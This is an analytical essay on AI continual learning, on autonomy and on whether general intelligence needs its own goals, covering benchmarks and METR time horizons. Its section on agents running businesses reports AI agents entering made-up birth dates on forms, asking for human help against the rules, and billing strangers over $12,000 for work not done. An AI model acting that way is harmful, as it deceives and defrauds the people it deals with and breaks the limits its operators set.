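Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' letters and wants the replies to follow its house style. The simplest method is in-context learning, in which the company pastes twenty good replies into the context. These examples influence each word the model generates until the software clears them at the end of the session.

The harness can also save notes and files, such as style rules, past replies, or a short program that checks a letter's format. Notes affect the next session only through in-context learning, and they preserve only what the agent wrote down and can find again.

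Test-time training, which is brief training at the time of use, does change the weights. The system turns the material it is given into practice exercises. For example, it can hide a sentence in each of the twenty replies and train the model to fill the gap. It then answers the letter with the adjusted weights. The skill disappears afterward unless the system saves those weights.

With lasting weight updates, the system adjusts its weights from experience during use and keeps the changes, without the developer retraining it. Nobody has to write down what it learned or look it up later.

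*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of learning at work, covers all these methods with one formula:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the system stores outside them, e is its experience, and U is the rule for learning from that experience. An agent with frozen weights can change only s.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989, researchers found that training a neural network on a new task could overwrite what it had learned from earlier ones. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is the main technical obstacle to lasting weight updates.

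A tiny model can show how this happens. Suppose the model predicts the price of a café order by multiplying the number of coffees by one weight and the number of cakes by another, then adding the results. Its first task is to price the breakfast special, which is one coffee and one cake for $6. Both weights start at zero, and training raises them equally until each is 3. The second task is to price a coffee on its own, which costs $5. An order without cake gives no information about the cake weight, so training changes only the coffee weight, from 3 to 5. The model now prices the coffee correctly but prices the special at $8.

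The model could have learned both tasks, since weights of 5 and 1 give both prices correctly. Training missed that solution because the error on the first task was never measured during training on the second. One remedy is to mix some of the old examples into the new training. Another is to restrict how the weights can change. If they can change only by equal and opposite amounts, the special stays at $6, and training on the single coffee leads to 5 and 1.

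In a large model, many skills share the same weights. Updates typically affect weights across the whole network, so interference between them can build up for as long as the model is in use (*Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026). Subspace Tuning, the method in *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), finds the directions in which each table of weights has its strongest effects and allows changes only in the weakest ones. The paper reports that models still learned the new task well with as much as 99% of the space protected, and that large models forgot almost nothing. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, also tends to avoid the strong directions and so causes less forgetting than training on worked examples.

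Forgetting therefore looks solvable. An agent that kept learning while in use would still need a way to decide which experiences should change its weights, because customers are sometimes mistaken or dishonest.

### The argument for lasting learning

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, subtitled "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck". He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models to help produce his podcast. The models were often good at the start, but he couldn't teach them to improve as he would an employee. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he describes writing an essay with a model's help. Its first suggestions are bad, so he rewrites whole paragraphs and shows it his versions. After about four paragraphs its suggestions become useful, but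 when the session ends, "this whole subtle understanding of my preferences and style is lost".

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more optimistic and said in August 2025 that some evidence supported that view.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection to models that stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and has to be updated continuously. If so, no amount of training beforehand could be enough. Sutton also thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally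 curable". He and Javed have a stake in being right, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.

In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) argued that an AI able to learn anything a human can must meet every requirement that air traffic control places on people. Controllers' rules can change daily, so the AI would have to keep learning throughout its working life without its designers' intervention, and new learning shouldn't erase old. The example supports the need for learning but not for any particular method of learning. If the minimum distance between aircraft changes, a controller can read the new figure off a card, and a model can read it from a file.

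The test scores from 2025 seem to support Patel. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, which they define as stably acquiring and storing new information from recent experience. This includes applying a user's preferences and corrections later without a reminder, which is the ability Patel found missing, and carrying out a learned procedure when given only its name. But many of the other abilities it covers involve remembering stories, films, events and sequences, and a harness that saved notes could handle much of this without changing the model. The zero is therefore better evidence about those two models as people used them in 2025 than about what an AI system can retain.

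### Whether notes are enough

Mowshowitz replies that Patel could solve his writing problem by using the model more skillfully. If a few paragraphs in Patel's style are enough to make the suggestions good, he can save examples and load them at the start of each session. This would probably work for style, but it is less promising for skills that nobody can capture in a few examples.

*Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) compares language models to Leonard Shelby, who in the film *Memento* cannot form new memories and relies on tattoos and Polaroids. Shelby's notes sometimes mislead him because he no longer remembers the circumstances in which he made them. An AI agent's notes can mislead it in a similar way.

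A model may also fail to use the right information even when it is in the context. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes 97 banking tasks in which the agent has to serve a simulated customer without being told the bank's policy. The best published results were around 25%, and they rose only to about 40% when the prompt included the documents relevant to the task.

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much keeping a record helps. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents with frozen weights played each game five or ten times and repeated the whole series three times from a blank start. The table gives the average score over all attempts, adjusted to make the games comparable, and the gain from the first few attempts to the last few.

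| What the agent keeps between attempts | Kimi K3: average | Kimi K3: gain | Claude Opus 5: average | Claude Opus 5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Full record of play | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Written lessons (Reflexion) | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| Rewritten instructions and a program (EvoTest) | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Experience kept by a coding harness (OpenCode) | 50.2 | +17.1 | 53.8 | +21.3 |

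The agents usually improved a lot when they had records and did not improve without them. Full records worked better than written lessons for Kimi K3 but not for Opus 5. Li and colleagues explain the advantage of full records with an example from a game about combining ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an EvoTest agent wrote itself a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record could have looked back and seen how little evidence supported the rule.

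Li and colleagues also had between 21 and 30 college students play each game. The best student's peak score in each game averaged 84.3, compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Over all attempts, Opus 5 averaged 62.3 and these students averaged 53.5. The researchers chose these students for their high peaks, so the typical student's peak must have been lower. Notes are therefore enough for a good agent to compete with strong human players at small, unfamiliar games.

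The agents sometimes learned details that did not carry over to the next attempt. In some games, the characters or the layout changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per attempt when nothing changed, but by only 2.23 in these games. The drop for Opus 5 was smaller, from 4.10 to 3.51. Some agents remembered which menu position had worked before and chose it again after the menu changed.

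### Learning at work

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to months of learning in a job than games that last a few attempts do. It has 120 tasks written by professionals in 89 roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. To pass a level, the agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which has about 27 items on average. In one task, a team maintains an old processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes in newer versions, uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security, and then documents the bugs for customers. Agents work through all 120 tasks in a fixed order with frozen weights, and the harness carries what they learn in each task into the next.

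The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.17% of the levels. When it could revise failed work once after some feedback, it passed 47.67% and finished all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. The test did not include GPT-6 or later models.

It is hard to tell how much these poor results have to do with learning on the job. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that finding out would require comparing each agent with a copy whose memory is wiped before every task, but it reports no such comparison. The share of completed tasks is also low partly because one failure ends a task. On the first run, Opus 5 passed 95 of the 120 first levels, 59 of the 95 second levels it reached, 45 of 59 third levels, 30 of 45 fourth levels and 24 of 30 fifth levels. Its success rate was about the same on fifth levels (80%) as on first levels (79%), although later levels have longer checklists. It may have learned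 from earlier levels, or the tasks in which it reached later levels may have been easier.

As with ARC-AGI-3, the harness made a large difference. GLM 5.3 passed 22.5% of levels with one harness and 6.2% with another. The test was also short, with Opus 5 active for about 33 hours on the first run, or 16 minutes per task, whereas the employees in Patel's argument improve over months.

### Whether frequent retraining is enough

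Another reply to Patel is that developers release new models every few months and can train them on whatever the old ones did badly. Companies can also train a copy of a model on their own work. If the updates come often enough, users may not care that the weights stay fixed in between.

Retraining could make a model very useful, but it is a poor argument for the model's generality, because someone at the developer has to notice what is missing, collect the data and run the training. If we count those people as part of the system, then a chess engine together with its programmers also keeps learning, since the programmers could extend it to play checkers.

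Patel (2025) notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that laboratories were paying a supply chain of companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this retraining would be pointless if a system that learns like a human were close, since it could pick up such skills on the job. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory might expect such a system in three years and still want to sell a model that can use Excel today.

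### Patel's change of mind

In November 2026 Patel greatly shortened his forecast for superintelligence, which earlier that year he would have put at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

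His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research is similar, because much of it consists of trying many ideas and measuring whether they work. He also cites METR, an independent evaluation organization, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI.

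In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published later that month, Patel still says that models lack basic learning capabilities. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". His view of what a general intelligence needs is much the same, but he now expects automated AI researchers, themselves narrow, to find the missing method for learning on the job, along with much else, in about a year.

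One of Patel's examples is already out of date. He names the speed at which people master a new video game as a key difference between humans and current AI, but two months earlier Astra had used fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. His video editor is a better example, because that job depends on judgment, built up over months, about what one employer likes.

### Henry Molaison

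The case of Henry Molaison helps show whether lasting learning is necessary for general intelligence or only for a successful career. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville treated Molaison's severe epilepsy by removing parts of both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Afterward Molaison could form almost no new conscious memories, and he forgot people soon after they left the room. Yet when Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the case in 1957, they reported his IQ as 112, slightly higher than before the operation. He could hold a conversation and solve a problem as long as nothing interrupted him.

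After the operation, Molaison could still reason about almost any everyday subject, though he could not form lasting memories of new facts and events. His intelligence seems to have remained general, so general intelligence probably does not require such memory. He was in roughly the position of a language model without notes, with a great deal of old knowledge but only a short time to use anything new.

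However, Molaison could still learn some things that lasted. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is awkward at first. He improved over three days and kept his progress between days, although he did not remember having done the task before. A defender of the criterion can therefore say that he still met it, but this kind of learning seems unlikely to have made him general, because he would still have understood a joke or a set of directions even if he had been unable to improve at tracing stars.

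Molaison had already learned normally for 27 years, and perhaps no one could become generally intelligent without a long history of learning. Even if so, this wouldn't count against language models in particular, because they have such a history in their training. It also wouldn't show that the learning has to continue.

Molaison could not have taken up plumbing at forty, though. He might have become quicker with a wrench, but he would have forgotten the customer, the fault and what he had already tried. He needed other people's care for the rest of his life. A career requires lasting learning, as does any skill that takes longer to learn than a person or system can keep the relevant information in mind. Whether generality requires it depends on which tasks count. People can do many tasks after a few minutes of instruction, without lasting learning, but a general intelligence would need it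 if it must be able to learn everything a human can learn in years, unless notes or a very long context can substitute for it.

Molaison's abilities also suggest a limit to what an agent can learn by keeping notes. He retained a skill he had practiced even though he couldn't remember practicing it. An agent that keeps notes has a record of its practice, but its underlying model doesn't change. That record is enough for some skills, especially if it includes working code. For other skills, such as riding a bicycle, nobody has managed to write down what practice teaches.

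### Speed of adaptation as a measure

Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring intelligence by how fast a system learns new skills and tasks. They consider it hopeless to test every possible skill one at a time, because the list is endless. Their measure applies equally whether a system learns through notes, weight updates or any other method.

But they do not specify a test, and the obvious ways to design one give different results. Speed could be measured in hours, examples, actions or money. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, Astra needed few actions but was expensive. A tester also has to choose some tasks, which brings back the problem of the list, and decide how skilled a system must become to count as having learned them. A system that already knows most of a task will seem to learn it quickly, which is why Chollet's formula corrects for prior knowledge and experience.

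The results from *Learn2Play Bench* show that a simple measure of improvement can be misleading. Of the eleven models tested in the same harness, Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain, 25.2 points, but Claude Opus 5.5 had a much higher average score, 61.0 to 51.1. A system that starts well has less left to gain. With Kimi K3, EvoTest had the same average as the full record but gained only 1.8 points between the early and late attempts. An agent that learned almost everything from its first attempt would produce a similar pattern, so ranking agents by gain alone would put the fastest learner near the bottom.

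Measuring how fast a system learns also doesn't show whether the learning lasts. Molaison could follow new instructions at once, and a model that learns a game in ten moves gets full credit even if it has to relearn it the next day. A tester could repeat the test a week later without further practice, and also check then whether the system has kept its earlier skills.

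## What autonomy means and how it is measured

A system could learn quickly, keep everything it learned, and still do nothing until someone gave it a task. People who find such a system incomplete often say it lacks autonomy, but the word has at least three meanings. It can mean operational autonomy (working without step-by-step direction), goal autonomy (setting one's own goals), or goal pursuit (choosing actions because one expects them to bring about a particular outcome).

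### Three senses of autonomy

In January 2026 Michael Truell, the chief executive of the coding company Cursor, announced that a swarm of AI agents had built a web browser that "kind of works". According to Goldman (2026), the agents ran for a week without human intervention. This is a clear case of operational autonomy, even if the browser was not very good. An assistant that wrote the same code in the same week but stopped after every file to ask a programmer what to do next would not qualify.

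A thermostat also works for years without direction, though its task is very simple. It comes close to pursuing a goal but does not, because it keeps the room at 20 degrees only by closing a switch whenever the room is colder than that. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. A guided missile does pursue a goal if it predicts where its target will be and picks the course most likely to hit it, because its choice depends on where each course would lead. ("Expecting" an outcome here requires only a prediction that guides the choice, not conscious thought.) A simpler missile that turns toward the hottest thing it detects is more like the thermostat.

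A child who decides to build a raft shows goal autonomy. The missile has none, because someone else chose its target. The browser agents come closer, because they must have set themselves many smaller goals, such as getting text to display, but all of these served the assignment. A goal can have an outside cause and still be one's own. The child may have got the idea from a story about pirates, but nobody assigned the raft, and the child is free to give it up.

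| | Operational autonomy | Goal pursuit | Goal autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes, at one simple task | no | no |
| Missile that predicts its target's path | yes, for a short flight | yes | no |
| Agents building a browser | yes, for a week | yes | only over subgoals |
| Child building a raft | not if an adult has to help with every knot | yes | yes |

Definitions of an AI agent often differ in which sense of autonomy they require. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. One from 1997 requires an autonomous agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda", while one from 1999 requires only that it act to meet its "design objectives". A 1995 textbook definition requires only sensing and acting, so it includes thermostats. *Defining AI Agents* treats autonomy and goal-directed behavior as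 separate dimensions, but it counts both forming and achieving objectives as goal-directed behavior, although the examples of the missile and the child show that these are different abilities.

### A philosophical minimum for agency

Some philosophers think that none of this is enough for real agency. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions. The first is individuality: the system itself, not an observer, marks the boundary between it and its surroundings. The second is interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. The third is normativity: the system regulates its activity according to norms, so its actions can go well or badly for the system itself.

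A bacterium meets all three conditions because it builds and repairs its own membrane, powers its own swimming, and adjusts that swimming in ways that help keep it alive. A stone rolling downhill fails the second condition. A muscle spasm starts within the body, but it fails the third because nothing regulates it. Barandiaran and colleagues concluded that even very simple models of protocells can qualify as agents, and did not restrict agency to living things.

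However, today's AI systems probably do not qualify. A coding agent acts on its environment and corrects itself when a test fails, so it arguably meets the second condition and something like the third. But engineers decide which weights, software and servers count as the agent, and other people keep the servers running. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing, and would stop running if it didn't, would come closer to qualifying.

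These conditions differ from both goal pursuit and intelligence. The bacterium meets them, although it probably doesn't predict the results of its actions. The missile makes predictions but doesn't maintain itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a less demanding idea of agency, which requires neither self-maintenance nor human-like mental states.

### Scales of autonomy

Morris and colleagues, who rated AI systems by performance and generality, also proposed a scale of autonomy that describes the role a system plays in people's work.

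| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | a person does everything |
| 1 | tool | a person uses a translation app to read a sign |
| 2 | consultant | a model summarizes documents on request |
| 3 | collaborator | a chess player trains with a chess program |
| 4 | expert | the AI leads the work, and people guide it or do parts of it |
| 5 | agent | a fully autonomous personal assistant |

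Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but Morris and colleagues stress that people may still prefer a lower level. The same model can be used as a consultant in one office and as an agent in another, so the levels describe how people use a system as much as what it can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapted their scale from the levels used for self-driving cars. It starts with a system that can act only as its principal (usually a person, but possibly another AI system) dictates. They rate three other properties separately. Efficacy is how much a system can affect its environment, goal complexity is how complicated a goal it can pursue, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do.

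The separate ratings are useful because a system can rate high on one property and low on another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems this way, including Waymo's driverless cars and ChatGPT-3.5. The cars act without a driver and can do a lot of physical harm, but they can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost anything, but without tools it could only produce text for someone to read.

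### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of operational autonomy is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. The calculation uses about 230 tasks in about 80 families (METR, 2026), and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times. Each model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

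METR next fits a logistic curve, which one can write as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

P is the model's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and k determines how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. The values of h and k are those that best fit the passes and failures.

Suppose a model makes the same number of attempts at tasks of four lengths, with the invented results below. The best fit is very close to h = 4 hours and k = 1.

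| Human time | Attempts that succeeded | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 56% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 17% | 20% |

This model's 50% horizon is four hours, but its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, is one hour. Anyone who needs reliable work therefore has to give it much shorter tasks.

According to METR, the horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

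METR also requires a long task to be a single piece of work. It would not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complex system is a better example, since each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The horizon therefore measures the ability to finish hard work without help, which is an important part of operational autonomy, but not whether a system could keep doing an easy job properly for a month.

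### The 2026 figures and their uncertainty

In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, was about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they take people instead of measuring it. Opus 4.6 also passed most of the tasks, which left too few failures to show where its success rate fell to half.

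By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The best models had improved a great deal since Opus 4.6, so 12 hours is too low for them.

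The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

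The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

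A larger problem is that the results may apply only partly to ordinary work. METR's original tasks came with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it timed were new to each project. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

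*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the METR-style horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a broader index of model ability, so some of the gap could come from that inference. But a test by the research group Epoch AI also suggests that models do less well at real work than such horizons imply. Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

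### Agents in business

Running a business tests whether an agent can keep going after its first plan fails, and there is no answer key. For *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real workplaces, had three models start five businesses each and try to make a profit. All 15 businesses lost money, from $18 to $503 each.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business opened on November 30, 2026 with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, email and a web browser. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to deliver within 24 hours.

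Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of funeral programs and permit reports for builders, but it spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost $256. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89. Andon Labs said the model won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

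Neon worked the most independently of the models but came last. It completed tasks that the others passed to a human, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on forms, which Fable refused to do. Astra requested human help 21 times, although the rules supposedly allowed none. Measuring autonomy by counting requests for help would therefore rank Neon highest, partly because it entered false information.

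The three-day trial was too short to show whether any of these businesses could have succeeded, since few new companies make a profit that quickly. The accounts also left out the cost of computing, which made the losses look smaller and meant that the agents did not have to earn enough to cover it.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and almost all chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours. The number of hours an agent runs unsupervised is therefore a poor measure of its autonomous work.

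Agents may do better in a business that is already established. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after a year of running a vending machine in Anthropic's office, AI was doing so well that people probably could not do much better. His company sells this kind of automation, but the contrast is plausible because an office vending machine already has customers.

### Measuring goal-directedness

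Astra's inactivity could have been a sensible way to pursue profit, or Astra could have failed to use abilities that would have made money. Profit alone cannot tell us which. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities by asking how fully a model uses its abilities toward the goal it has been given. In simplified form, their measure is:

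goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks whose heights it can learn only by taking rough measurements. Testers first test separately how well it can measure, choose and stack blocks. From the results, they calculate that it should be able to build a tower of 60 centimeters. Random choices would give 20 centimeters, and the model builds 48. Its goal-directedness is (48 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.7. A clumsier model would score 1 if it could build only a 40-centimeter tower and did so.

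Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. Most models did not use their abilities fully. A model's goal-directedness, meaning how fully it used its abilities to pursue a given goal, was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance, which suggests that the measure reflects more than skill. Prompting the models to try harder made only a moderate difference.

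These models are now old. The method also assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the separate parts. If it is equally careless there, the testers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. The testers also choose the goal, so a low score could come from a model that gives up easily or from one that is pursuing a different goal. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model could set its own goal.

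## Whether autonomous goal pursuit is part of general intelligence

Most arguments for counting goal pursuit as part of general intelligence give good reasons to require the *ability* to pursue a goal, but much weaker reasons to require goals of one's own. A model that scored a perfect 1 on Everitt's measure of goal-directedness would meet the first requirement but not the second, because it would put all its abilities into any goal someone gave it and do nothing when given none.

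### Arguments for including it

The shortest argument that general intelligence includes autonomous goal pursuit starts from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. A system can achieve a goal only if it has one, so a general intelligence must have goals. But someone else can supply them. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reward comes from the environment, so an agent can score well without having had any goal before the test began. A system can also have an ability without wanting to use it, just as a locksmith can know how to open a lock without wanting to open it.

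A defender can reply that an agent that ignored the reward would score badly however much it knew. This is right, so on this definition a general intelligence must be able to take up a goal and act on it, though the goal doesn't have to outlast the test. People who define intelligence differently can also reject the first premise. According to The Decoder, LeCun thinks intelligence comes down to predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. A planner needs a goal, but it doesn't have to choose that goal itself.

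A better argument is that a system in an unfamiliar world has to look for most of the useful information. To do that, it must decide what to find out, which means setting goals that nobody gave it. So if a general intelligence must be able to learn about unfamiliar worlds, it must be able to set its own goals. *ARC-AGI-3* makes roughly this argument, and describes the player as choosing targets from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues".

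However, the player may not need any drive of its own. A model presses an unknown key to learn what it does, but only because the prompt told it to win. The same is true of automated research. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes a system called Albert in which one part explores with laboratory tools, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a third picks the hypothesis to test next. Albert makes many choices, but people gave it the task of discovering the laws.

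The best reply is that exploration often comes before any task. A child who has already opened every kitchen cupboard can find the flour quickly when someone asks for it, while a system that sits idle until it is given a task has to start searching then. Curiosity gives a real advantage here, but an owner could get much of it by telling the system to explore whenever it has no other task. The child explores without being told to, and whether that matters is mainly a question about open-endedness.

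Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, argues that things matter to an organism because it depends on its surroundings and has to keep maintaining itself. A trainer can reward a dog with food because the dog already needs food, but a reward makes no difference to a machine that needs nothing. Because nothing matters to such a machine, it has no problems of its own to solve, and Bruiger concludes that its intelligence belongs to its creators. Barandiaran and colleagues' condition that actions must go well or badly for the agent itself comes from a similar view of life and mind.

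But someone can solve a problem that isn't their own, as when a bored accountant finds the mistake in a stranger's tax return. A machine's intelligence also can't all belong to its creators, because AI has solved problems whose answers they did not know, including the Millennium Prize problem that Patel cited. Bruiger could reply that the accountant has other things at stake, and that people, not the AI, wanted the proof. Both points are true, but they are about whose purposes the intelligence serves, not how many kinds of problem it can handle.

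Bruiger also makes the stronger suggestion that a system able to carry out any goal but with none of its own may be "a contradiction in terms". Bruiger's reason is that an intelligent system has to divide the world into categories, and only its own preferences could give it a basis for choosing them. Yet people often work with distinctions that matter only to someone else, as when a translator preserves a legal distinction for a client. Bruiger answers that learning about someone's preferences isn't the same as having them, but it is hard to name a task for which learning about them would not be enough.

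The last argument for inclusion is about who frames the problems. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that the problems AI solves are well-structured, as chess is, with a starting point, a set of possible moves and a test for success. Most real problems are not like this, and much of the work is deciding what to solve. People who want to protect Venice, for instance, have to decide whether to raise the city or build flood barriers. A general intelligence should be able to do all of this work, from noticing a problem to checking the answer. Roitblat lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model's success, including the training data, the choice of problem and the prompt, and one that the machine contributes, adjusting its parameters. He calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt" and concludes that models with so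 much of it can be neither autonomous nor generally intelligent.

Several items on the list would count against people too, because nobody chooses the layout of their own brain. The evidence has also changed. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes research from the first idea to the finished paper, and reports that one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop. Later models have also found new mathematical insights of the kind that Roitblat thought the models of 2025 could repeat but not discover. His example is the insight that 31 dominoes can't cover a checkerboard missing two opposite corners, because each domino covers one square of each color and the missing corners are the same color.

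Roitblat could reply that people still chose the field and the standard of success. But even if his whole argument is right, it shows only that a general intelligence must be able to frame problems, which a system can do on request. For example, an adviser can tell a mayor which of the city's problems is most worth solving without having any ambitions for the city.

### Goals without intelligence, and intelligence without goals

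People who argue that goal pursuit and intelligence are separate point to examples of each without the other. A guided missile predicts where its target will be and can do nothing else. A dragonfly, which has a tiny brain and a small range of behavior, hunts in much the same way, by flying toward where its prey is about to be. The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further and describes today's AI as agency without intelligence. These examples show that goal pursuit isn't enough for general intelligence, but they don't show that general intelligence is possible without it.

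The standard example of intelligence without goals is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Suppose an oracle could answer any question about plumbing, law or physics as well as the best human expert, including questions nobody had asked before. It would be hard to call this oracle narrow, even though it would do nothing between questions and have no goal for how people used its answers.

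One objection is that the oracle has a goal, to give correct answers. But Karnofsky (2012) notes in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that one can fit a goal to any set of actions. By that standard, even a stone has the goal of lying still. An oracle does not pursue a goal in any stricter sense if it chooses each answer because the evidence supports it, regardless of the answer's effects.

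A more serious objection is that, to answer hard questions, the oracle may have to decide which line of reasoning to try, which result to check and when to give up. That looks like setting and pursuing subgoals, so an oracle good enough to be general might need some goal pursuit. Someone who favors separation can accept this, because such subgoals end when the answer is ready. But the oracle example then shows only that a general intelligence could lack *lasting* goals, not that it could lack all goal pursuit.

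### Three designs

Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticizing the organization now called MIRI for assuming that an AGI would be an agent. He proposed a "tool" instead, modeled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. In his account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some result, given the data they have. An agent then takes the action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. He distinguished this tool from the oracle that MIRI had discussed, which had its own goals and which people had to keep confined.

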